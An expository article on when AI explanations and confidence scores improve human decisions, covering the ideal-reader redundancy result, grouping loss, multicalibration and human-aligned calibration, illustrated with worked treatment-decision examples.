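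They also claim that a forecaster who gives 99% whenever it will rain and 1% whenever it won't can do worse than the constant forecast. This is a mistake, and their own formula gives a gap of 0. Someone whose threshold for acting is between 1% and 99% makes the right choice every day, and someone with a more extreme threshold does the same thing every day, as they would with a constant forecast of 50%. Hu and Wu reach the same conclusion about a forecaster who gives 75% whenever the event will happen and 25% whenever it won't.

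An overconfident forecaster, however, can do worse than the constant forecast. Suppose the forecasts are 0% and 100% when the true chances of rain are 1% and 99%. Covering equipment costs 1, and rain on uncovered equipment costs 200, so covering is worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%. With the constant forecast, people cover the equipment every day, at a cost of 1. With the overconfident one, they leave it uncovered on the 0% days, when the expected damage is 2, which raises their average daily cost to 1.5. The constant forecast's gap over the overconfident one is only 0.01, because it does better only at thresholds below 1% or above 99%, while the gap in the other direction is 0.49.

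Tiny changes in a score can make the gap jump. If it always rained after a forecast of 49.9% and never after one of 50.1%, someone with a threshold of 50% would be wrong every day, although the forecasts barely differ from a constant 50%. Feng and Tang prove that any measure that tracks the gap closely must be this sensitive.

The gap is practical to estimate because it requires only past scores and outcomes, and halving the error takes about four times as many cases. Feng and Tang used it to compare four large language models as forecasters of the weather and of Bitcoin, and found that they could rank most pairs if they ignored very small gaps. They also tried six common methods of recalibrating a score after training. Several of these often made the forecasts less useful for decisions even as they reduced average calibration error. This can happen when a method merges scores that should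 stay separate.

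## Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader

Suppose a doctor has already read the patient's whole record and seen the AI's prediction. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation would then be worthless if the doctor were an ideal reader. Their Proposition 1 concerns explanations computed from the record and the prediction, z = E(x, ŷ), and states that

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

This holds for any payoffs and any method E, so a better explanation method can't get around it.

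### The proof from Bayes' rule

Suppose the patient records in the treatment example contain only a blood test and a temperature, and the AI's prediction ŷ is its score.

| Record | Patients | Sick | Score | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High blood test | 200 | 150 | 60% | "Mainly the blood test" |
| Fever only | 200 | 90 | 60% | "Mainly the fever" |
| Neither | 600 | 60 | 10% | "No strong signs" |

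A doctor who has read the record knows which row the patient is in. In the top row, all 150 sick patients and all 50 healthy ones get the same explanation, "mainly the blood test", so seeing it doesn't change the 75% risk the doctor had already estimated from the record.

In general, Bayes' rule gives

p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ) × p(z | x, ŷ, s) / p(z | x, ŷ).

The blog post *Model explanations should be pragmatic, with RSA and RL* uses a ratio like this one to measure how much an explanation shifts the probability of a label. It concludes that a good explanation must be more likely under one label than another. But if z = E(x, ŷ), the record and the prediction determine the explanation, so the ratio's numerator and denominator are both 1 in every state. Neither the posterior nor the best action changes.

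Guo and colleagues derive the same result from Blackwell's theorem. A doctor with x and ŷ can compute z, and a doctor with all three can ignore z. Each set of signals is therefore a garbling of the other, so the two sets are equally valuable for every decision.

By the same argument, the prediction is redundant too. The model computes ŷ from x, so R(x, ŷ) = R(x), and an ideal reader with the whole record has no use for the AI. Hullman concludes in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* that the best achievable performance depends on the task, not on the explanation method. Replacing LIME with SHAP, for example, can't improve it.

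### The proof from information theory

The mutual information between the state and a signal measures how much the signal reduces uncertainty about the state on average:

I(s; v) = Σ p(s, v) log [p(s | v) / p(s)].

Information is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. In the table above, the score provides 0.147 nats of information about the patient's condition, and the record provides 0.166.

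According to the data-processing inequality, processing a signal without looking at the state can't increase its mutual information with the state. The explanation therefore carries no more information than the record and prediction from which it was computed. This alone doesn't prove that it adds nothing, because two signals can each carry little information but complement each other. The proof has to apply the inequality to the whole bundle (x, ŷ, z), which is also a processed version of (x, ŷ). The bundle can't carry more information than (x, ŷ), and it can't carry less, because it contains them. Since

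I(s; x, ŷ, z) = I(s; x, ŷ) + I(s; z | x, ŷ),

the last term must be zero. That term is the conditional mutual information, which is what z reveals about the state to someone who already knows x and ŷ.

*Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) shows when the payoff-based proof from Bayes' rule agrees with this information-based one. It proves that a summary of some data is as good as the full data for every loss function if and only if the full data and the target are independent once the summary is known, which is equivalent to their conditional mutual information given the summary being zero.

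An explanation can add information without increasing the payoff. For a doctor who has only the score, the explanation in the table adds 0.019 nats of information, but with the original payoffs it is worth nothing because it never changes the treatment.

The information proof has the advantage that it extends to explanations that add only a little. If losses range from 0 to L, Györfi and colleagues' bound implies that a signal adding I nats can improve the average payoff by at most

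L √(I / 2).

To apply the bound, we define the loss as how much worse an action is than the best action for that state. The largest loss in the treatment example is then 10, for failing to treat a sick patient, and the bound is 0.98. This is far above the true value of 0, but computing the bound requires only L and I, and it shrinks to zero as the added information does.

### Adding randomness

Guo and colleagues' proof assumes that the same record and prediction always produce the same explanation. LIME and language models don't meet this assumption because their output can vary by chance.

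The result still holds when the explanation is chosen partly at random, as long as the randomness has nothing to do with the patient's condition. If a coin toss helps to choose the explanation, p(z | x, ŷ, s) may be one half instead of 1, but it is still the same for sick and healthy patients, so the ratio in Bayes' rule is still 1. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder, 2025) allows for randomly degraded signals of this kind, and the best achievable loss is never lower with the degraded signal than with the original.

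Randomness in an explanation can lead to worse decisions by a doctor who hasn't read the record, just as random errors in a displayed label can. If a needless treatment counts as a loss of 15, the explanation is worth 0.75 to a doctor who has only the score. If the system swapped "mainly the blood test" and "mainly the fever" at random 20% of the time, the risks after the two explanations would be 69% and 51% instead of 75% and 45%, and the explanation's value would fall to 0.45.

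An explanation with a random element can still inform someone who hasn't seen the input. Guo and colleagues analyse a task in which people judge whether a review is deceptive, and one type of explanation highlights ten words chosen at random. These highlights add nothing for an ideal reader who has the whole review, but someone who saw only the ten words would learn something from them, because they come from the review.

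### Two comparisons that are easy to confuse

The proposition applies to a reader who already has both the record and the prediction. An explanation can still add value for a reader who has only the prediction. The next table gives the average payoffs when a needless treatment lowers the payoff by 15.

| What the ideal reader already has | Without explanation | With explanation | Value of explanation |
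|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Record and score | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

An explanation can add at most R(x) − R(ŷ) to the prediction alone, which is the value of the rest of the record. In this example the explanation adds all of that value, but only by telling the doctor which symptom the patient has. Showing the blood test and the temperature next to the score would add just as much. If an experiment hides the record from its participants, the benefit it attributes to the explanation may therefore come from the facts the explanation mentions.

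The proposition holds even when the reader has private knowledge. In the earlier example, an ideal reader who knew about the unrecorded drug would combine that fact with the record directly, so the AI's weights would add nothing. The weights can help a doctor who has to correct the score without the full record, or who can't work out the combined risk.

### Readers who don't know the risks

The ideal reader knows the exact risk for every possible record. Real doctors have to estimate risks from experience, and an explanation can add to that experience.

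Suppose a patient has an unusual combination of symptoms. The doctor's knowledge of such patients is equivalent to having seen ten of them, three of whom were sick (a Beta(3, 7) distribution for the risk). The estimated risk is 30%, so with the original payoffs the doctor doesn't treat. The explanation then shows five similar patients from the training data, four of whom were sick. The estimated risk rises to 7 out of 15, or 47%, so the doctor now treats.

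Seeing the five patients is worth 0.28 per decision, averaged over their possible outcomes. Knowing the exact risk would be worth 0.63, which is the most any explanation could add by teaching this doctor about risks. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) uses mutual information to bound the general form of this gap, between someone who knows the distribution and someone who has to learn it from data.

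These figures leave out the AI's score. The model learned from the same five patients, so a doctor who had already raised the estimate because of the score would count those patients twice. The doctor also has to know how the system chose the five. If it favored sick patients, the fact that four of the five were sick is much weaker evidence.

Doctors can also learn about risks from feature weights, though less directly. A doctor who doesn't know whether fever matters for this disease can learn that it raises the risk predicted by a model trained on thousands of patients. How much to trust this depends on the model.

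### Readers who don't know the model

An ideal reader who has the record doesn't need to know anything about the model, because the model's output is redundant. The model's quality matters to a doctor who relies on its score instead of the record.

Suppose such a doctor thinks there is a 25% chance that the model is using patients' ID numbers, in which case its scores are meaningless and the risk is 30% whatever the score. For a patient who scores 60%, the doctor then estimates a risk of 52.5% and treats. An explanation that revealed whether the model used ID numbers would let the doctor avoid treating patients because of meaningless scores, which would be worth 0.125 for each patient who scores 60%. But the fault would affect the model's scores for every patient, so a single check before the hospital installed the system would be as useful as an explanation for every patient.

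Understanding a simplified version of a model can be as useful as understanding the model itself, depending on how the decision-maker deals with what the simplification leaves out. *Explaining Models* considers a decision-maker who can't understand the true relationship between inputs and outputs and is given a simpler formula as an explanation. If the decision-maker maximises the average payoff, a formula fitted by ordinary least squares is as good as understanding the true relationship. If the decision-maker maximises the worst-case payoff, no explanation helps.

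### Outside data

Proposition 1 doesn't allow for the stored data that many explanation methods use, such as the records of the five similar patients.

An ideal reader who knows that the risk for a given record is exactly 45% learns nothing about a new patient with that record from the outcomes of earlier patients. Similar cases help real doctors only because the doctors don't know the risks.

Retrieved documents can help even an ideal reader if they contain facts about the patient. Suppose the AI finds a letter from another hospital reporting a scan that isn't in the record. If w is the letter, quoting it in full is worth R(x, w) − R(x). That value comes from the letter itself, so a doctor who found it with an ordinary search would gain just as much. But a retrieved treatment guideline, like the five patients, describes risks in general, which the ideal reader already knows.

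If the model read the letter before making its prediction, the letter is part of the model's input, and the proposition applies only to doctors who have also read it. This condition is hard to meet when a system searches thousands of pages before answering.

### Other states and other payoffs

The proof also requires the state to be a fact about the patient. If the question is whether the developer trained the model on toxic text, an explanation that draws on the model's internal workings can provide evidence missing from the prompt and the output. Hullman illustrates the fixed ceiling with such an audit, but the ceiling doesn't apply there because the explanation isn't a function of the prompt and the output.

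Explanations can also show that the payoffs assumed in a decision problem are wrong. In a comment on Hullman's post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a reader imagines an AI counsellor that advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the AI explains that she would regret it because the department mistreats women, she may enrol out of indignation, because she cares about more than avoiding regret. Hullman agrees that a fuller account of explanations should cover cases where the decision problem may be misspecified.

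### Does offering an explanation assume irrationality?

Guo and colleagues argue that anyone who promotes explanations of this kind makes assumptions about how well informed people are and about their "irrationality relative to an idealized Bayesian utility-maximizing agent". They describe, for example, an imperfect reader who knows the right probabilities but sometimes chooses the wrong action. An explanation could help this reader judge whether the prediction is correct and so decide when to follow it.

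No real user knows the joint distribution. Hullman (2025), in *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory*, accepts that people typically lack complete information, but says that researchers don't usually know how much is missing. Researchers can still use the ideal reader to calculate an upper bound on how well users could do, because they don't need to know what users are missing to calculate it.

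That is a good defence of the benchmark, but it doesn't justify the word "irrationality". The doctor who learned from five similar patients lacked experience, but used Bayes' rule correctly and chose the best action both before and after seeing them. Offering an explanation assumes only that the reader lacks something the ideal reader has, which may be access to the record, knowledge of the risks, or the ability to work out what they imply.

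The corollary also shows that the proposition can't explain the experimental results by itself, because predictions are just as redundant as explanations to an ideal reader with the record. In experiments, predictions tend to help people, while explanations mostly fail to add anything more. The participants must have lacked something that the predictions supplied, so the value of an explanation depends on how much people still lack once they have the prediction and its confidence score.

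## When a confidence score carries everything an explanation could

The proof by Guo and colleagues doesn't cover a doctor who looks at the AI's score without reading the patient's record, because an explanation could then supply facts that the score leaves out, but some scores already include all the relevant information.

### When the score is enough

Suppose the score equals the true probability of sickness given everything the model saw, c = p(sick | x), and the doctor knows nothing else about the patient. No explanation computed from the record can then improve the decision. Take all the patients who score 60% and get the same explanation. Each of them has a 60% risk given their record, so 60% of them are sick, whatever the explanation is. In symbols,

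p(sick | c, z) = c,

and the best action is the same with or without z.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that a score keeps all of the record's information about the outcome exactly when it is sufficient, which means that all patients with the same score have the same risk. A sufficient score doesn't have to equal the true probability.

A doctor who knows how a score is miscalibrated can therefore correct it and lose nothing, as with the earlier 40% score that meant a 20% risk. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves that moving the treatment threshold works just as well, as long as higher scores always go with higher risks. If the true risk is always three quarters of the score, treating patients who score above 44% is the same as converting every score to a risk and treating patients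 whose risk is above one third. Both methods require a table of past scores and outcomes, but neither requires an explanation of each prediction.

This works only if each score needs the same correction every time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. A stated confidence of 80% might then mean 70% accuracy on hard questions and 90% on easy ones. A reader who can't tell which questions are hard has to use the average accuracy for that score.

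### Adding the doctor's own evidence

Doctors usually know something that isn't in the record. Call it w, and suppose that w is independent of the record given the state: among sick patients the two are unrelated, and among healthy patients too. Bayes' rule then takes a simple form in odds, where the odds of sickness are the probability of "sick" divided by the probability of "healthy":

posterior odds = prior odds × p(x | sick) / p(x | healthy) × p(w | sick) / p(w | healthy).

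The second factor is the model's evidence and the third is the doctor's. If the score c is the true probability given the record, the first two factors multiply to c / (1 − c), so the doctor needs only c and w.

In the treatment example, the prior odds are 300 to 700, or 0.43. A score of 60% occurs in 80% of sick patients and 23% of healthy ones, so it multiplies the odds by 3.5, to 1.5. If the doctor then examines the patient and finds nothing wrong, which happens with 20% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones, the odds fall by a factor of four to 0.375, a risk of 27%, and the doctor doesn't treat. The examination raises the average payoff from 1.6 to 1.76. SHAP weights showing that the blood test contributed 30 points wouldn't change any of these decisions, because the score already includes the blood test.

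Independence is a strong condition. The unrecorded drug in the earlier example violates it because the drug changes what the blood test result means. In such cases, an explanation can help even when the score is the true probability given the record.

### Why calibration falls short

A calibrated score can still be far from sufficient. In the earlier example, half of the 400 patients who score 60% have a 90% risk and the other half have a 30% risk. An explanation that shows which half a patient belongs to raises the average payoff from 1.6 to 1.7.

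Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a similar split in real data. They studied a language model's answers to computer-security questions, each with a score estimating the probability that it was correct. Among answers that scored between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%, so the score looked well calibrated. But when the model's written reasoning covered several plausible answers, only 50.0% of its final answers were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. Someone who needs 70% accuracy before relying on an answer would accept all of these answers if they saw only the score, but would do better to check those where the reasoning covered several plausible answers. The comparison involves fewer than 100 answers and was chosen as an illustration, but a gap of 40 percentage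 points is too large to be explained by chance.

### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate how much a score hides. The quantity is called grouping loss, and for squared error it is the variance of the true risks among cases with the same score:

GL(c) = Var[p(sick | x) | c].

It is 0.3² = 0.09 for the 90% and 30% halves, and 0.0225 for the earlier split into 75% and 45%. It is zero exactly when the score is sufficient.

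Grouping loss is one of three parts of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting "sick" as 1 and "healthy" as 0. The other parts are calibration loss, from scores that don't match the observed rates, and irreducible loss, from uncertainty that remains even with the whole record. If the patients who score 10% all have the same risk, the Brier score in the example is 0.15, the sum of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.036 averaged over all patients, and an irreducible loss of 0.114. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that with logarithmic loss instead of squared error, the grouping part equals I(s; x | c), the conditional mutual information from the previous section. In this example, it is 0.082 nats.

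A Brier score alone can't show whether a model's confidence is miscalibrated or merely imprecise. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 language models by the Brier scores of their stated confidence. The best two models each score 0.103 and the worst scores 0.367, compared with 0.1875 for calibrated random guessing. The worst model must be badly miscalibrated, since it does worse than guessing, but the scores don't show how much of the best models' error an explanation could remove.

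Grouping loss also doesn't translate directly into payoff, because hidden variation matters only if it crosses the treatment threshold. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* gives bounds on the payoff lost. Let t be the threshold and let Δ be the benefit of treating a sick patient plus the cost of treating a healthy one, which is 15 in the treatment example. Among patients with a calibrated score of c, knowing the true risks can add at most

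½ Δ [√(GL + (c − t)²) − |c − t|]

per patient. There is also a lower bound, which is above zero once the risks vary too much to all be on one side of the threshold. For the 90% and 30% halves the bounds are as follows.

| Cost of needless treatment | Threshold | Lower bound | Actual gain | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0 | 0.25 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 60% | 2.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

These are gains per patient in the 60% group, so multiplying by 0.4 gives an average gain over all patients of 0.1 in the first row and 1.5 in the second. For the same grouping loss, the gain is 15 times as large when the score is at the threshold.

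### How much scores hide in practice

Nobody can observe a patient's true risk, so researchers estimate grouping loss from outcomes. The method in *Beyond calibration* trains a decision tree on some of the cases with similar scores. The tree divides them by their features into regions with different outcome rates. The method then uses the remaining cases to estimate how much the rates differ between regions. This gives a lower bound on grouping loss, because risks can also vary within a region.

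The estimate needs two corrections. First, observed rates in small regions differ by chance. If 40 patients all have a 60% risk and the tree puts them in two regions of 20, the variance of the two observed rates will still average 0.006. Second, merging nearby scores into one bin adds variation that the original scores already showed.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers. Most had substantial grouping loss on pictures in unfamiliar styles, such as paintings and tattoos, and recalibrating the scores didn't remove it. The researchers found little or none on ordinary photographs like those in the training data. Similarly, a language model that sorted questions by topic had grouping loss on new topics but showed no sign of it on the topics it was trained on. The method can miss differences that the tree doesn't find, so these results don't prove that scores are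 sufficient in familiar settings.

More recently, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, found that language models' internal values also carried information about errors that no rescaling of the confidence score could recover. They trained predictors of whether an answer was correct, using the model's internal values along with its answer probabilities. On yes/no questions, for all four models tested, these predictors had a Brier score 0.012 to 0.017 lower than versions of the same predictors reduced to a function of the original confidence.

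The loss can affect decisions too. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* tested six models on 14 hate-speech datasets at a range of thresholds, and measured how much additional training improved decisions beyond recalibration. The estimated payoff loss from grouping explained about half of the variation in that improvement, while accuracy measures and the usual calibration errors explained a tenth or less.

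### More than two possible states

When the state has more than two values, a score for the predicted label alone can omit information that the decision depends on. Suppose an AI reports "flu, 60%" for a group of patients. The remaining 40% is the probability of pneumonia for half of them and of a cold for the other half. Antibiotics are worth 10 if the patient has pneumonia and −2 otherwise. A doctor who sees only "flu, 60%" estimates a 20% chance of pneumonia and gives everyone antibiotics, for an average payoff of 0.4. A doctor who sees all three probabilities gives antibiotics only to the first half, for an average payoff of 1.4.

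An explanation that mentioned a shadow on the lung might produce the same improvement, but displaying the second probability would too. If the full list gives the true probability of every state, the earlier proof applies, and an explanation adds nothing for a reader without private knowledge.

Calibration has several versions. A classifier is top-label calibrated if its predicted label is right as often as the score for that label implies. Classwise calibration requires each state, considered separately, to occur as often as its score implies. Joint calibration requires that, among cases with the same full list of probabilities, every state occurs at its listed rate. Joint calibration is the strongest version but needs far more data, because few cases share the same list. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used the top-label version for their image classifiers because there were too few pictures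 of each class for the classwise version.

### Putting the missing information into the score

If an explanation predicts outcomes beyond the score, a developer can use it to make a better score:

c′ = p(sick | c, z).

An ideal reader without private knowledge does as well with c′ alone as with both c and z, because c′ is already the posterior. The developer needs past cases with known outcomes to estimate c′. The doctor then no longer needs to interpret the explanation.

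Multicalibration is a practical version of this idea. It requires a score to be calibrated both overall and within each of many groups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 as a fairness condition. A typical algorithm finds the group and score value where the score is furthest from the observed rate, giving more weight to larger sets of cases. It replaces the score there with the observed rate and repeats until all remaining errors are small.

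Suppose the half of patients with a 90% rate in the example are those with a high blood test. If the groups are "high blood test" and "all patients", the algorithm first changes the score of the 200 patients with high blood tests from 60% to 90%. The 200 patients still scored at 60% have an observed rate of 30%, so it then changes their score to 30%. Each step lowers the Brier score by 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018, so the two steps remove the whole grouping loss of 0.036. A doctor who sees only the new score earns 1.7.

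Fedorova and colleagues did this with the written reasoning. A language model answered questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and the answers defined the groups. Adding these groups to groups based on topic lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions. The method requires only that features of the reasoning correlate with errors, even if the reasoning doesn't describe how the model reached its answer.

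Ordinary recalibration can increase grouping loss. In one example in *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), it raised the estimated loss from 0.95 to 1.14, while correcting subgroups separately reduced the estimate to zero.

Multicalibration corrects only the groups that someone thought to include, and small groups need a lot of data. A lower Brier score also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In one test by Dey and colleagues, the rule accepted an answer if its score was at least 0.9 and otherwise sent it for review. A repair lowered a model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero.

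### Fitting the score to the doctor's own confidence

Multicalibration can also help when the doctor's evidence overlaps with the model's. Suppose a harmless chronic condition makes patients look unwell and raises their blood values, so it worries the doctor and increases the AI's score. Before seeing the score, the doctor records low or high confidence that the patient is sick.

| AI score | Doctor's confidence | Patients | Sick | Risk |
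|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Low | 500 | 20 | 4% |
| 10% | High | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 60% | Low | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | High | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The score is calibrated, and overall, 35% of the patients who worry the doctor are sick, compared with 29% of the others. But among the patients who worry the doctor, those with a score of 60% have a lower risk than those with a score of 10%. The best policy treats the 40% and 70% groups, for an average payoff of 1.75. This policy is strange because a worried doctor has to treat when the AI's score is low and not when it is high.

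Under a more natural, monotone policy, a doctor who treats one patient also treats anyone for whom both the score and the doctor's own confidence are at least as high. The best monotone policy here treats everyone except the 4% group and earns 1.7. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the score is perfectly calibrated but every monotone policy does worse than the best possible policy. This can happen even if the score equals the true probability given the record.

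Their solution is to align the score with the person's confidence. A score is α-aligned if the risk never falls by more than α when the score and the person's confidence both rise or stay the same, apart from a fraction of at most α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence. Some monotone policy then comes within

α × [10 + 1.5 × 5] = 17.5α

of the best average payoff, where 10 is the benefit of treating a sick patient and 5 is the cost of treating a healthy one. With α = 0.01 the loss is at most 0.175. For large α the guarantee is weak: the biggest violation in the table is 40 percentage points, from 70% to 30%, which allows a loss of 7 when the actual loss is 0.05.

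Multicalibrating the score within each level of the doctor's confidence is enough to achieve alignment. In the example, the AI would use the doctor's recorded confidence and display 4%, 40%, 70% or 30%. The doctor could then treat everyone above one third and earn the full 1.75. But doctors have to commit to a judgment before seeing the score, and the developer needs outcomes for many such judgments.

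The 2023 paper tested the theory on existing data from 471 people who judged paintings, sarcasm, incomes and photographs of cities with an AI's help. People with the AI did better than the AI alone only on the cities task, where the AI's confidence score was best aligned with their own confidence. This is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, because there were only four tasks and they also differed in other ways.

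Their later experiment, *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), varied alignment among 703 participants. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from it, and could revise the guess after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When participants' first guesses were wrong for the pile, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the better colour at least 15 percentage points more often. But the poorly aligned group had also seen more misleading cards, so alignment wasn't the only difference.

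Another group, which allows a cleaner comparison, saw cards biased in the same way as the poorly aligned group's, but with an AI score that the researchers had multicalibrated on other participants' confidence. Multicalibration cut the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the share of best final guesses by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for that gain was strong when the first guess was right and weak when it was wrong.

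## Explanations that let people use knowledge the model lacks

A score can be the best possible prediction from the model's input and still be useless to a person who has other information. Suppose somebody tosses two fair coins, and the state is 1 if they land differently and 0 if they match. The model's input is one coin, and the person sees the other. Whichever way the model's coin lands, both states are equally likely, so the model gives every case a score of 50%. That is the true probability given the model's input, but it doesn't help the person predict the state. If an explanation shows how the model's coin landed, the person can compare it with their own coin and work out the state.

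If a correct guess pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0, and w is the person's coin, then

R(w, c) = ½ and R(w, c, z) = 1.

The score adds nothing to what the person knows, and the explanation adds as much as any signal could. This is consistent with the proof about the ideal reader because that proof applies only to someone who already has the model's input.

Many explanations would fail here. SHAP and LIME would both give the model's coin a weight of zero, because the model predicts 50% whichever way the coin lands. The person needs to know how that coin landed, and a display limited to the features with the largest weights would leave it out.

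### Complements and substitutes

Two signals V and W are complements if each is worth more to someone who already has the other:

R(V, W) − R(W) > R(V) − R(∅).

Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who has the other. The coins are an extreme case of complements. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) measures value by the reduction in squared prediction error, and on that measure each coin alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth ¼. The unrecorded drug and the blood test in the earlier example are a milder case of complements.

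*Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that the same signals can be complements in one decision and substitutes in another. Suppose two people see the same blood test result, and each also sees a separate coin flip. If the decision depends on the blood test, the second person's information adds nothing to the first's. But if it depends on whether the coins differ, neither person's information helps without the other's.

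A person's knowledge can also complement the AI's prediction without an explanation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, using unrelated evidence. A doctor who treats only when the risk is above one third wouldn't treat after one flag, when the risk is 6.5%, but would after two, when it is 83.1%. Either flag is nearly useless without the other, but the doctor can combine them without knowing why the AI flagged the patient.

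### Evidence that may already be in the score

The odds rule lets a doctor add independent evidence to a score, but it can be hard to know whether the evidence is independent. Suppose the AI puts a patient's risk at 60% and the doctor notices a reassuring finding that, by itself, divides the odds of sickness by four. If the model didn't use the finding, or anything related to it, the risk falls to 27%, as it did after the examination in the earlier example, and treatment is wrong. If the model did use the finding, the 60% already reflects it and treatment is right.

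In general, when the score is the true probability given the record x, the rule is

posterior odds = c / (1 − c) × p(w | sick, x) / p(w | healthy, x).

The last ratio measures what the finding w adds to the record. It is ¼ if the finding is independent of the record given the state, and 1 if the record already contains the finding.

The doctor could tell which ratio applies from an explanation that lists the inputs the model used. Suppose the model used the finding for half of such patients. Without the list, the doctor can't tell which half a patient is in. The average risk is 44%, so the doctor treats everyone, for an average payoff of 1.55. With the list, the doctor treats only the patients whose risk is 60%, and the average payoff rises to 2. The list is therefore worth 0.45 per patient, even though it contains no new information about anyone's health.

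If the model uses the same fields for every patient, the hospital can tell doctors once, during their training, which fields those are. A list for each patient is useful when the inputs vary, for example because some records are incomplete or the system searches free-text notes.

A list of inputs also can't settle cases of partial overlap. Suppose the reassuring finding is a normal temperature, which isn't in the record, but the model used a normal white-cell count, which tends to go with it. The score then already reflects part of what the temperature shows, even though temperature isn't on the list. The doctor should probably divide the odds by something between one and four, but would need to know how closely the two measurements are related to choose the number.

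### What double counting costs

Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses a simple model to work out how much loss this mistake causes. A person estimates a number, called the state, such as the severity of a disease, and the loss is the squared error of the estimate. There are many small, independent cues about the state. The person and the AI each average a subset of these cues, and the subsets may overlap. The overlap λ is the fraction of the AI's cues that the person already has.

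Precision is one divided by the variance, so a more precise signal has less error. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precisions of the prior, the person's signal and the AI's signal. The person alone has an expected loss of 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone has 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A). A person who sees the AI's estimate and treats it as independent has a loss of

1/T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The first term is what the loss would be if the two signals were independent. The second comes from the overlap and is zero when λ is zero.

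In the model, an explanation could report the average of the AI's new cues separately from the cues the person already had. The person could then correctly treat the new part as independent, and the loss would be 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H + (1 − λ)τ_A). The next table assumes an overlap of 60% and a precision of 1 for both the prior and the person's signal.

| AI precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI's estimate | Person with AI's new evidence |
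|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.481 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.431 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.385 |

A weak AI makes the person's estimate slightly worse, because the harm from double counting exceeds the benefit of the few new cues. A moderately good AI improves it. When the AI is strong, the person would do better by copying its estimate than by combining it with their own. But in every row, someone who sees the new evidence separately does better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

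The overlap determines which of these cases can occur. If it is below one half, even a weak AI helps a person who double counts. Above one half, the AI helps only if its precision is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), which is 0.4 in the table. Above

½ + τ_H / (2(τ₀ + τ_H)),

or 75% here, a person who double counts never does better than both the AI alone and the person alone. Decisions should then go to whichever of the two is more precise.

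The paper concludes that if AI keeps improving and people keep double counting, the AI alone must eventually do best. That holds only if the AI can get enough of the evidence. In the table's example, the AI overtakes the assisted person at a precision of 1.21. With an overlap of 60%, it can reach that level only if it has access to at least 73% of the person's own evidence. A doctor who gets a third of their evidence from talking to the patient would therefore stay useful, unless the AI could use recordings of those conversations.

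### Choosing which facts to show

In the two-coin example, the useful explanation was a fact from the model's input. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies algorithms that pick a few facts from a long record and show them instead of a prediction. The reader can combine these facts with private knowledge and check that they are true.

What the reader learns depends on whether they think about why the algorithm chose those facts. A naive reader considers only the facts on the screen, while a sophisticated reader also knows the selection rule and draws conclusions from what is missing. For example, a record might have many unrelated yes/no items, each present in 10% of patients, and the screen might have room for a tenth of them. If the screen shows the same items for every patient, a reader who guesses the whole record has an average squared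 error of 0.081 per item. Showing the items that are present instead reduces the error to 0.009 for a naive reader, who still gives every hidden item a 10% chance, and almost to zero for a sophisticated reader, who knows that the hidden items are absent.

That rule works well for both readers, but a rule designed for a sophisticated reader can badly mislead a naive one. In one of Guo and Spiess's examples, the first fact is 0 or 1, the second is 0 or a large odd number, here 9, and all four combinations are equally likely. The screen can show only one fact. It shows the first if their sum is odd and the second otherwise. A sophisticated reader can always work out both facts. A naive reader's average squared error is 10.25, but it would be 0.25 if the screen always showed the second fact.

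Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive readers. They prove that finding the best rule for a sophisticated reader is NP-hard even when the screen has room for only one fact, so no known method is fast for every large problem. For a naive reader and a small screen, a computer can try every selection.

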